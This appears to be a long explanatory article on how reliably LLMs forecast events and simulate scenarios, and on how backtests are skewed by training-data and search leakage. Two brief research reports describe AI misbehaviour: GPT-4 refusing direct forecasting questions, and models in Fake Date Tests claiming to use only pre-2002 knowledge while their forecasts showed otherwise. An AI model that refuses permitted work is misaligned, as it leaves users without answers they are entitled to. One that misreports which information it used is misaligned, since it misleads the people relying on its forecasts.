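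In the tournaments, people or fixed templates set the questions before the forecasting starts, whereas a model that writes a scenario also has to choose which events to include. The official could collect well-calibrated probabilities about lawsuits and protests and still be unprepared if a new bypass opens in the tenth month and empties the city centre.

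## Do models forecast worse when they write stories?

The best available test suggests that models forecast worse when they write stories. Given the same news, 11 of 12 models were less accurate when asked for a short film script than when asked for a forecast. But all 12 models are now old, and storytelling may not be the only cause, because the script also left them less room to reason.

### The likeliest text and the likeliest event

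An LLM is first trained to predict the next word of a text. This makes it good at estimating what people write next, which can differ from what happens next because people write about some events more often than others.

Suppose 100 cities introduce a charge on cars and retailers sue in 10 of them. Newspapers publish 30 articles about each city with a lawsuit and two about each of the others. The 10 cities with lawsuits then account for 300 of the 480 articles, or 62.5 percent. A model that continued a typical article would mention lawsuits far more often than they happen. Novelists and screenwriters are even more selective, since a plot needs something to go wrong. The best forecast for the 18 months may be that people will grumble and then get used to the charge, which would make a poor story.

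The training text also includes statistics, which a model can draw on when asked about base rates. A request for a story more closely resembles the news features and novels in that text.

Stories can also contain too few surprises. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads. Yet that sequence has only a 2.8 percent chance, and ten tosses produce three tails on average. Similarly, a writer who picks the most likely next event at every step leaves out all the surprises, though nearly every real 18-month period contains some. A model's stories could therefore include too many lawsuits and too few unexpected bypasses.

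### Predicting the Oscars with a story

An early experiment found that stories helped. In the spring of 2023, Pham and Cunningham (2024, *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022. OpenAI said at the time that both models' training data ended in September 2021. One prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model.

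| Award | Actual winner | GPT-4 right when asked directly | GPT-4 right in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from refusals. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 named nobody in almost half of its answers and several people in another 26. It chose one person in only 26, and 19 of those choices were right. Refusals explain less of the difference for Best Actress. When asked directly, GPT-4 chose Kristen Stewart 26 times, Olivia Colman 20 times and Chastain only 13 times, but Chastain was the most common winner in its stories.

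GPT-4 refused to forecast monthly inflation and unemployment when asked directly. In a scene where an economics professor announced the figures, its inflation numbers were mostly wrong. It did better when the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Its typical unemployment figures followed the real decline over the year. Its inflation figures were closer to what consumers had expected in a survey than to actual inflation, and they varied widely, from about 2.5 to 6.25 percent for October 2021 alone. A range that wide will often contain the right answer, so containing it is weak evidence of foresight. When the prompt also mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the inflation figures in the Powell scene were lower and less accurate.

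Naming Kotsur 100 times out of 100 is suspiciously accurate, because the award ceremonies that usually foreshadow the Oscars had not taken place by September 2021. Some text from 2022 may have reached the model, for example while OpenAI was adjusting it after the main training. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about things the models could not have predicted, including lottery numbers and the 2022 college basketball champion, and the models failed to answer correctly. They also note that ChatGPT gained web search after they had collected the Oscar answers. This evidence makes a general leak less likely, but GPT-4 could still have seen a few reports about the Oscars, which were widely covered.

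Another explanation is that a model with a mild preference for one answer may give it nearly every time. A model can be this consistent and still be wrong. In GPT-3.5's stories, J. K. Simmons received the award Kotsur won in 83 of 100 runs, and Kotsur received it in two.

### The same news, with and without a script

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, the economist Janna Lu adapted this method for a larger test of 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024. Lu gave each model the same news summaries with a direct prompt and a narrative prompt. The direct prompt told the model to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates, weigh the arguments on each side and give a range before its final probability. The narrative prompt asked for a film scene set just after the question's deadline, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock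 mention the probability they had given. Lu ran each prompt five times and scored the median.

| Model | Brier score, direct | Brier score, script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

DeepSeek-V3's forecasts in the script were worse than always saying 50 percent. Only Qwen3-235B improved, and by much less than the margin of error. On another 130 questions from autumn 2024, the script made 10 of the 12 models worse, but o3's loss shrank from 0.063 to 0.017.

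The script made the two Claude models underconfident. They assigned probabilities of about 50 percent to events that happened about 80 percent of the time.

The prompts also differed in ways unrelated to fiction. The script had to be under 150 words, while the direct prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The script prompt said that the forecasters were never wrong. Lu's result is therefore good evidence against replacing careful reasoning with a short script, but it doesn't isolate the effect of telling a story. A cleaner test would let the model reason at equal length under both prompts, then have it write either a story or a plain report of the same length before giving a probability.

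The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 had no news in 2023 and often refused the direct question, so asking for a story had an advantage if it produced any answer at all. Lu's models had news and usually answered directly. For a model that will answer a direct question, Lu's evidence is much stronger, because it comes from hundreds of scored probabilities instead of a few awards and two economic series. Neither study tested a simulation like the official's, in which a chain of different events leads to an outcome.

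No published study appears to have repeated either experiment with late-2026 models. Newer models usually reason at length before writing anything, including a script, and this might reduce the harm. But o3 also reasoned before answering and had one of the largest losses.

### What a prompt can repair

Stories seem to do less harm when they are only a step towards a forecast. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations, using 100 ForecastBench questions and four models from 2024 that were given no news. Asking a model to imagine different scenarios, or to simulate a debate or a dialogue, before answering made no significant difference.

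Few of the other variations helped either. Asking models how often similar events had happened improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.014. In the main analysis, these gains were too small to distinguish from chance. They were significant only in a simpler analysis that treated the forecasts as independent, although many shared a question or a model.

Two prompt variations clearly worsened the score. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster updates a starting probability with each piece of evidence, worsened it by 0.030, and asking the model to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one worsened it by 0.033. The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points from 50 percent, compared with 13 for the plain request. One possible reason is that a formula gives a model more places to insert a made-up number.

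Schoenegger and colleagues then tried longer prompts that combined the more promising instructions, and prompts from earlier research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. None reliably beat the plain request, even after they added two reasoning models. A prompt written by superforecasters made the score 0.023 worse.

Wording can get a model to answer a question it would have refused, or to consider the base rate, but it can't supply missing facts. If the retailers' association has already hired a lawyer and the model has no access to that information, no instruction will make its forecast account for that.

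### When news makes a forecast worse

A news search can supply such facts, and the live tests show that it usually improves forecasts a great deal. But news can also mislead a model. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from early 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question was asked.

One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model correctly answered no, because few trading days remained and the index had struggled to pass 6,000. After reading about "record highs" and analysts' higher targets, it answered yes. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, because the latest headlines outweighed the longer record.

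Rumours caused a similar error. A model was asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June, and it said no with 85 percent confidence. It switched to yes after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, although the question required them to be in force. In a third case, search snippets led the model to misread a question about when applications would open for MATS. The model had at first correctly taken MATS to be an academic programme, but the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

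The effect of news depended on the subject and the model. With news, all four models got more finance questions right, but the three older models' combined score on entertainment fell from 50 to 35 out of 75. GPT-5, the newest, did not get worse in any subject, and its total rose from 94 to 99 out of 150. With only 25 questions per subject, many of these differences could be luck.

The study's Brier scores are less reliable than these counts. GPT-4.1 got 88 percent of the geopolitics questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, the score would have been at most 0.34. The model may sometimes have output its confidence in "no" when the scoring required the probability of "yes".

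For the car charge, a search will probably find a retailer threatening to sue, because news outlets report threats. It is much less likely to find an article about an association that considered suing and dropped the idea. A model that includes the threat in a story can easily make the lawsuit the next event.

### Familiar puzzles and altered ones

If a model judges probability by how well a story fits, it should also make the conjunction error and rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that older models often did, but larger and newer models seemed to have overcome such errors. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues put ten classic questions about beliefs, including a conjunction problem, to 12 models released by 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten,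 while its predecessor did so for two.

But these were well-known psychology questions, and the answers may have appeared many times in a model's training data. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested this possibility in October with Jev, a fast decision model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 attempts, but it got an edited version with the same logic wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 percent.

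Jev was also wrong 54 percent of the time across 30 more problems, so the edited problem wasn't an isolated case. It got nine of them wrong every time and eleven right every time. On two problems, its accuracy went from 0 to 100 percent when Imperatrice and colleagues swapped the order of the answers.

Jev doesn't write out its reasoning, so models that write scenarios may do better. But they also have trouble with unfamiliar versions of familiar problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports that eight recent models averaged 96 percent on textbook probability exercises and 59 percent on counterintuitive ones. GPT-5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive ones, at 84 percent. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average.

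Models can fail even when the altered problem is easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), one puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they easily can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models solved the famous versions of such puzzles but often failed the easy ones, sometimes by repeating the reasoning for the hard version. They did better when the same easy problem was about, for example, football fans instead of chameleons, which suggests that remembering the original contributed to the failures.

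Avena and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to their problems. A wrong answer with an explanation written by another model reduced accuracy by 34 percent, compared with 11 percent for a wrong answer alone and 7 percent for one with an explanation made up by the researchers. Being misled in this way is a particular risk in simulations where models play the mayor, the retailers and the judge, because each model reads what the others wrote, including convincing mistakes.

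### Do 70 runs in 100 mean 70 percent?

Jev's 500 identical wrong answers show that runs can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a lawsuit appears in 70 of the official's 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the model's long-run rate is probably between 61 and 79 percent. More runs would narrow that range, but the figure would still measure how often the model writes about a lawsuit rather than how likely one is in the city.

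That rate may not even match the model's own stated probability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers told a model that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. The model could repeat the figure when asked, but the probabilities it gave to heads and tails when producing a toss didn't match it. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may say 7 more than 60 percent of the time. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found a similar mismatch in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, although all their answers were valid outcomes.

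*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the fault to the individual answer and argues that it carries over into any total calculated from repeated answers. In the extreme case, a model always writes the likelier outcome. If it gives a lawsuit a 60 percent chance and a cut in the charge a 40 percent chance, all 100 runs will include the lawsuit and none will include the cut.

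The count also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. If a word has probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T its probability becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the story depends on a single word, with a 70 percent chance of "sue" and a 30 percent chance of "settle". At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "sue" rises to 84 percent, and at 2 it falls to 60 percent. Real stories depend on many words, so the effect is harder to calculate, but the official could still change the number of lawsuits by changing the temperature, without learning anything about the city.

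Stable results can still be inaccurate. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) had a GPT model write hundreds of economic scenarios twice, with identical instructions and news. Only 54 percent of the growth shocks were the same in both sets, yet the resulting estimates of investment risk were almost identical. An investor can therefore expect a similar estimate next time, but both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

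### How weather forecasters use repeated runs

Weather forecasters also run a simulation many times, in what they call an ensemble, and count how often it rains. Each run starts from slightly different conditions, because nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly and small differences grow. Many weather centres also vary the model itself. The spread between the runs is meant to represent what forecasters don't know about the weather.

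The official's 100 runs all start from the same description of the city. They differ because the software picks words at random, and that randomness has no particular connection to what the official doesn't know, such as whether the retailers can afford a lawyer. Varying those facts between runs would make the runs more like an ensemble. Using several LLMs might also help, but they have learned from much of the same text and may share its errors.

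Forecasters check the counts even from carefully designed ensembles. They collect all the days on which about 70 percent of runs showed rain and check how often it rained. For a quantity such as temperature, they can sort the runs from lowest to highest and see where the actual value falls. With nine runs there are ten possible places, including below the lowest run and above the highest. If the runs represent the uncertainty well, the actual value should fall in each place about one time in ten, and so outside the whole range on about 20 percent of days. If it falls outside the range on 50 percent of days, the runs are too similar.

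Ensembles have often been too narrow in this way. Forecasters widen the spread and correct the average using past errors, which they can measure because they get a new result every day. To do the same, the official would need simulations of many cities, all written before the outcomes were known.

This correction is still needed after impossible stories are removed. *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems* (2026) deleted scenarios that broke a system's rules and compared the remaining ones with a reference simulator. In the simpler of two systems, the calibration error was very large, at 0.741 both before and after the deletions. The official could likewise delete every run with a legal or geographical mistake and still have far too many lawsuits in the remaining runs.

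### Getting more varied stories

LLM runs are also likely to be too similar to each other. In the research that Hu and colleagues review, current models produced fewer distinct answers than human writers and repeated the same plot elements across stories. Models also made a narrower range of claims about the world than a simple web search returned. Larger models were sometimes less varied than smaller ones. Part of the cause is the training that makes models helpful, since variety fell with each stage of it. Simulated people also disagree with each other too little.

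*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes one remedy, *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of one answer many times. The official might ask for five different ways the first 18 months could go. This is useful for exploring because it can bring up outcomes that rarely appear in separate runs. But the method's developers mainly tested whether it increased variety, and the probabilities given for five different stories can still be badly wrong.

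Another method, from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), has the model accept or reject proposed coin tosses instead of inventing them. This made the tosses less biased, but the paper still describes ordinary random-number software as the better tool where it is available.

The official could use such software for the main turning points of the story. When the story reaches the protest, the official prompts the model for the probability that the retailers sue, and the model gives 35 percent. A random-number generator then decides whether they sue, and the model continues the story from there. Over many runs, about 35 percent of the protests will lead to a lawsuit, so counting the lawsuits only reproduces the model's estimate. The runs are more useful for combinations of events that are hard to work out by hand, such as how often a case is still open on election day and the council then cuts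 the charge. Those counts will be accurate only if the model's probabilities are accurate at each turning point, including how much a lawsuit changes the chance of a cut.

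## Can a simulation be tested on past events when the model has read how they ended?

The official could test a model on past car charges instead of waiting 18 months. London began charging drivers in 2003, Stockholm in 2006 and New York in 2025. The official could ask the model to forecast the effects of one of these charges as if it hadn't started yet, and score the answers the same afternoon.

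This is a backtest, a method economists have long used on statistical models. They fit a model to data up to some date, forecast the next period and compare the forecast with what happened. A statistical model fitted to data up to 2002 contains no information about 2003. But an LLM released in 2026 was almost certainly trained on text about London's charge, so an accurate forecast of the fall in traffic may just be recall. *HindsightBench* (2026) cites a finance example in which the risk-adjusted returns of LLM trading agents fell by half once the test moved past their training cutoff.

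A backtest can be fair if the events happened after the model's training cutoff and nothing else reveals the outcome to the model, but both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is an instruction, such as "It is January 2003. Use nothing you know from after this date." Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably read the answers. The other 276 resolved after all the cutoffs. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only what was known on 1 January 2023 removed 48 percent of this gap in Brier scores.

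Some of that remaining gap may be due to how far ahead the model had to forecast. The older questions resolved within about 16 months of the pretend date, and the newer ones at least two years after it. Even a forecaster who knew nothing after January 2023 would find the nearer events easier.

Comparing models on questions from the same three months gives better evidence. On questions from the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, had 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. DeepSeek-V3.2 might have remembered the outcomes or only the news that led up to them, but the instruction should have ruled out using either.

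The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions and 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress, which would make a backtest on London less reliable. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't expose the problem either, because models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events in their explanations, yet had a larger remaining gap than the others.

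Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for the same fault without needing to know any outcomes. One of their prompts gave American growth, inflation and interest rates for May 2005, told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate in May 2006. The model Kimi-K2 said it was using only information up to 2002 and forecast 5 percent, which was the actual rate. That could have been good reasoning or luck, so the researchers repeated such prompts with the same economic figures but a date far beyond the model's release. A model that obeyed the instruction should give much the same forecasts for both dates, and none of the models tested did. The test isn't perfect, because a model that obeyed might still be less sure about an economy decades after its permitted knowledge ended than about one three years after.

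Later events may influence a model's forecast partly because the model confuses their order, but newer models can tell which events came later, and that doesn't prevent the influence. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, found that GPT-4.1 put five 20th-century events in the right order only 45 percent of the time, though it knew the year of each, and never correctly ordered 20. GPT-5 made no mistakes on lists of any length when given enough time to reason.

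Hiding the city's name is unlikely to help much, because a capital with a £5 daily charge and a mayor who won office as an independent is easy to recognise. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier research on economic data in which masking did not prevent recall.

### When does a model's knowledge end?

If a model can't set aside outcomes in its training data, the official can test it on events from after its training cutoff. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees that the data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. In October, newspapers had already discussed a possible visit, so the answer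 may have been a guess.

A chatbot's hidden instructions can also contain facts from after its knowledge cutoff. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't work well. In *evals* (2026), FutureSearch measured the cutoffs of three models whose developers don't publish them, by asking about dated events and finding the last month each model got right. When asked for their cutoffs, two of the models gave dates months away from the measured ones, and the third never answered. A model's knowledge can also become sparse before its official cutoff. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, but it answered none of five questions about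 that month's events correctly, including one about the winner of Eurovision.

### Search results from the future

A model that doesn't remember an outcome can still look it up. Most backtests that allow web search try to prevent this with the search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters on Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting around 100 pages per question from searches limited to dates before the question opened.

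For 71 percent of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major later information, and for 41 percent it returned at least one page that contained the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent. An LLM graded the pages, so individual grades are uncertain, but it agreed with human graders on 76 percent of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

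The leaks had several causes. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating until 2023. It also let through a genuine 2016 article with a sidebar link to news of a December 2023 launch. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran, a timeline running to 2025 listed no war, which was nearly as informative as a direct answer. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included Finland's joining NATO in 2023.

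El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages from these searches to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, for 93 questions from after its cutoff. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than always predicting 50 percent. With pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer, the score improved to 0.108. The researchers had chosen questions for which a search returned the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

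Even a search that returns only old pages can leak information about later events through the order of its results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. If the official searches for objections to a car charge in 2002, today's search engine may put the objection that later mattered at the top.

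Some researchers add further filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes using an LLM to reject pages with later content, cutting off data tools at the forecast date, and blocking the websites used to settle the questions. *OracleProto* (2026) still found later facts in 1.37 percent of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. If leaks were spread at random, a system that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one, though many leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question.

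Deleting pages that reveal the outcome can also bias the test. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before someone updated it with the result. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the backtest leaves out the article entirely, which makes the question easier than it was.

### Questions that give away the answer

Knowing that a backtest question has already been resolved can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021, but a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

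Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10 percent in another were trivial for the same reason. The official would make the same mistake by asking whether New York will abolish its charge before 2040. In a backtest run in 2026, that question can have an answer only if the city has already abolished the charge. The official can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now.

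Questions written after the event are often worse. Many researchers have an LLM turn old news articles into questions, but newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set built this way included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand unless they already knew something about the case. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the set. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the set was too specific to be a real forecasting question, though they call this a subjective judgment.

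Someone writing questions today about London's charge might ask whether the department store John Lewis would blame it for weak sales on Oxford Street. John Lewis did, and the model could guess that from the question. To avoid hinting at answers, the official could apply the table of questions written for the invented city, unchanged, to every real one.

### Why a worse score after the cutoff proves little

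Suppose the official scores a model on a few hundred past questions. Its Brier score is 0.15 on those that resolved before its cutoff and 0.20 on those that resolved after. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that such a gap does not establish that the model remembered answers, and that the absence of a gap does not establish that the test was clean, although researchers often draw both conclusions.

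Researchers first ran the usual check for remembered outcomes on questions where it should have found nothing. They used five leading models and only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read an answer. They split each model's questions at the middle date and compared how much the model had improved on the crowd's forecasts in each half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score. The check would have wrongly indicated that all four remembered outcomes that were still in the future when their training data ended.

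Their explanation is that a model's background knowledge becomes outdated. A model trained on text up to August contains more relevant information about politics in September than in the following March, and that information can legitimately be used in a forecast. A backtest score therefore reflects forecasting skill, recent background knowledge and memorized outcomes, and the last two both depend on how close the event is to the training cutoff.

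More data won't separate leakage from differences in question difficulty. The official can measure the score of 0.15 on the older questions very precisely, but can't observe what the model would have scored without remembering any outcomes. That score might have been 0.15, meaning no leakage, or 0.20, or in principle anything up to 1. Even if the model had scored the same on the older and newer questions, the older ones might have been harder, with remembered answers making up the difference. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with this whole range, so estimating leakage requires information from outside the backtest.

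### How much a faint memory helps

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would put the chance of a lawsuit at 30 percent, and the retailers did sue. If a faint memory of the case moves the model's forecast halfway to the truth, from 0.3 to 0.65, the squared error falls from 0.7² = 0.49 to 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Perfect recall would reduce the error to zero, so the faint memory produces three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would.

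If a model's memory of an event moves its forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome, the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w). At w = 0.3, it falls by 51 percent. If the event happened, the same shift moves a forecast of 50 percent only to 65 percent. That looks like ordinary uncertainty, so searching for suspiciously confident forecasts won't detect the memory's effect.

Leakage inflates a model's score most on surprising events, the ones for which a planner most wants to know whether the model can be trusted. If a forecast made without knowing the outcome had given the event a 90 percent chance, its squared error would have been only 0.01, and even perfect recall could reduce the error by no more than that.

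Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of leaked outcomes by training two copies of the same model. Both were trained on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), except that news-style documents about past questions stated the outcomes for only one copy. A single document about a question improved that copy's Brier score on the question by about 0.01 compared with the other copy's, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

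### Correcting a score for leakage

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to use outside information to estimate leakage. The first compares a model's error on events just before and just after its training cutoff. Background knowledge goes stale gradually, so without leakage the error should change smoothly across the cutoff. With leakage, the error should jump, because the training data stops including outcomes at that point. If the average error is 0.16 just before the cutoff and 0.21 just after it, the estimated leakage is 0.05. This works only if the cutoff is known to within about a month and nothing else makes questions suddenly harder at that date. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, so a jump in December 2025 can't be used to estimate leakage for events in London in 2003.

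The other method uses a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. The second model can be less accurate overall, but its accuracy has to decline in the same way as its knowledge gets older. Suppose the tested model's error rises by 0.05 from the older questions to the newer ones, and the second model's rises by 0.03. The extra 0.02 is the estimated leakage. Adding it to the measured score of 0.15 gives a *leakage-adjusted score* of 0.17.

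A poorly matched comparison model can falsely suggest leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is old and weak, they estimated leakage of 0.055 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When they used GPT-5, a closer match, the estimate was no longer significant.

The experiment with planted leaks shows that a jump is better evidence that leakage exists than of how much to subtract for it. The cutoff method detected the leak, finding a jump of 0.052 in the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 in the copy that hadn't. But the true improvement from reading them averaged only 0.024 per question. Most of the planted documents reported that something hadn't happened, which made the model lean towards "no" and do worse on later questions, and that widened the jump.

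On commercial models, the two methods found no significant leakage in five cases where the simple before-and-after gap had suggested it. They found one likely leak, in GPT-5.5, whose error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff compared with forecasts that earlier models had made in real time. That comparison had only 60 questions from before the cutoff, but jumps at dates where no cutoff existed never exceeded 0.048. The five negative results could still hide smaller leaks, because most of the tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more, which is as large as the difference between many competing forecasters.

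### Checking the reasons claim by claim

These methods do not identify which forecasts were contaminated. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) examines the reasons a model gives for its forecast. An LLM splits the explanation into single claims, and a search establishes when each first became public. Claims that became public after the forecast date count as leaks, weighted by how much they changed the forecast.

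The weights are *Shapley values*, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among the players. Suppose a model predicts a cut in the charge for two reasons. One is that the mayor faces an election, which was known at the time. The other is that the council announced a discount in the 14th month, which was not yet known. The election alone improves the forecast's score by 0.10, the discount alone by 0.30, and both together by 0.36. The election therefore adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes second, an average of 0.08. The discount adds 0.30 or 0.26, an average of 0.28. Since the discount is the leaked information, the leaked share is 0.28 out of 0.36, or 78 percent. The researchers call this share Shapley-DCLR, for "decision-critical leakage rate".

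They also built a forecasting system, TimeSPEC, that runs such a check before it answers. It searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. It then removes every claim it can date to after the cutoff, searches again for replacements and checks those too. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed the check.

The main test used 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models:

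| Method | Qwen3.5-35B: leaked share, Brier score | Kimi-K2.5: leaked share, Brier score | Claude Sonnet 4: leaked share, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Told the date, reviews its own answer | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Search with a date filter | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

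The date-filtered search produced the best scores and the most leakage. TimeSPEC removed most of the leakage and kept much of the improvement in scores. Another 827 questions were about events after the models' training cutoffs, so the models couldn't have remembered the outcomes. But when they searched, 17 to 19 percent of their reasons, by weight, used information from after the prediction date. TimeSPEC reduced that to between 3 and 4 percent.

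The audit is good at catching leaks from search, because a leaked page usually shows up as a claim, but it gives much weaker evidence about memory. Li and colleagues' models produced explanations with no sign of leaked information while their scores still benefited from what they had read. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.132 on these old questions without search, and removing its leaked claims made almost no difference. Either its few leaked claims didn't matter or memory affected its forecasts without appearing in its reasons, and the audit can't show which.

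### Freezing the web

A safer way to allow research is to save web pages before the outcome is known and let the model search only those. FutureSearch built one of the first such tests for LLM systems, with tens of thousands of pages for each of several hundred questions. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that its results were comparable to those of live forecasting. The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, and can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score.

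A team can change one instruction and run the new version on the same questions and pages as the old one, which a live tournament doesn't allow. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a run over the 1,907 questions then in the question set's third edition takes hours and costs about $2,000. FutureSearch still treats live tournaments as the final test, because a team that keeps adjusting its system to one set of questions can overfit to it.

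FutureSearch has to save pages for its archive while a question is still open, so nobody can now build a similar archive for Stockholm in 2005. Its search tool sends each query to a live search engine and then removes any pages that aren't in the archive from the results, so today's rankings can still influence what the model reads first.

A frozen archive also doesn't stop the model from remembering outcomes. Claude Opus 5's cutoff, May 2026, is as late as the dates of some questions in the third edition. FutureSearch checked whether the model's advantage was largest on questions that resolved soon after its training, and found the opposite. If Zhang and Stadie are right, that pattern can't prove that the model wasn't remembering outcomes. The company's review of the model's biggest wins is more convincing, because every important source the model cited was older than the question, but the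 review would also miss a memory that didn't appear in the model's output.

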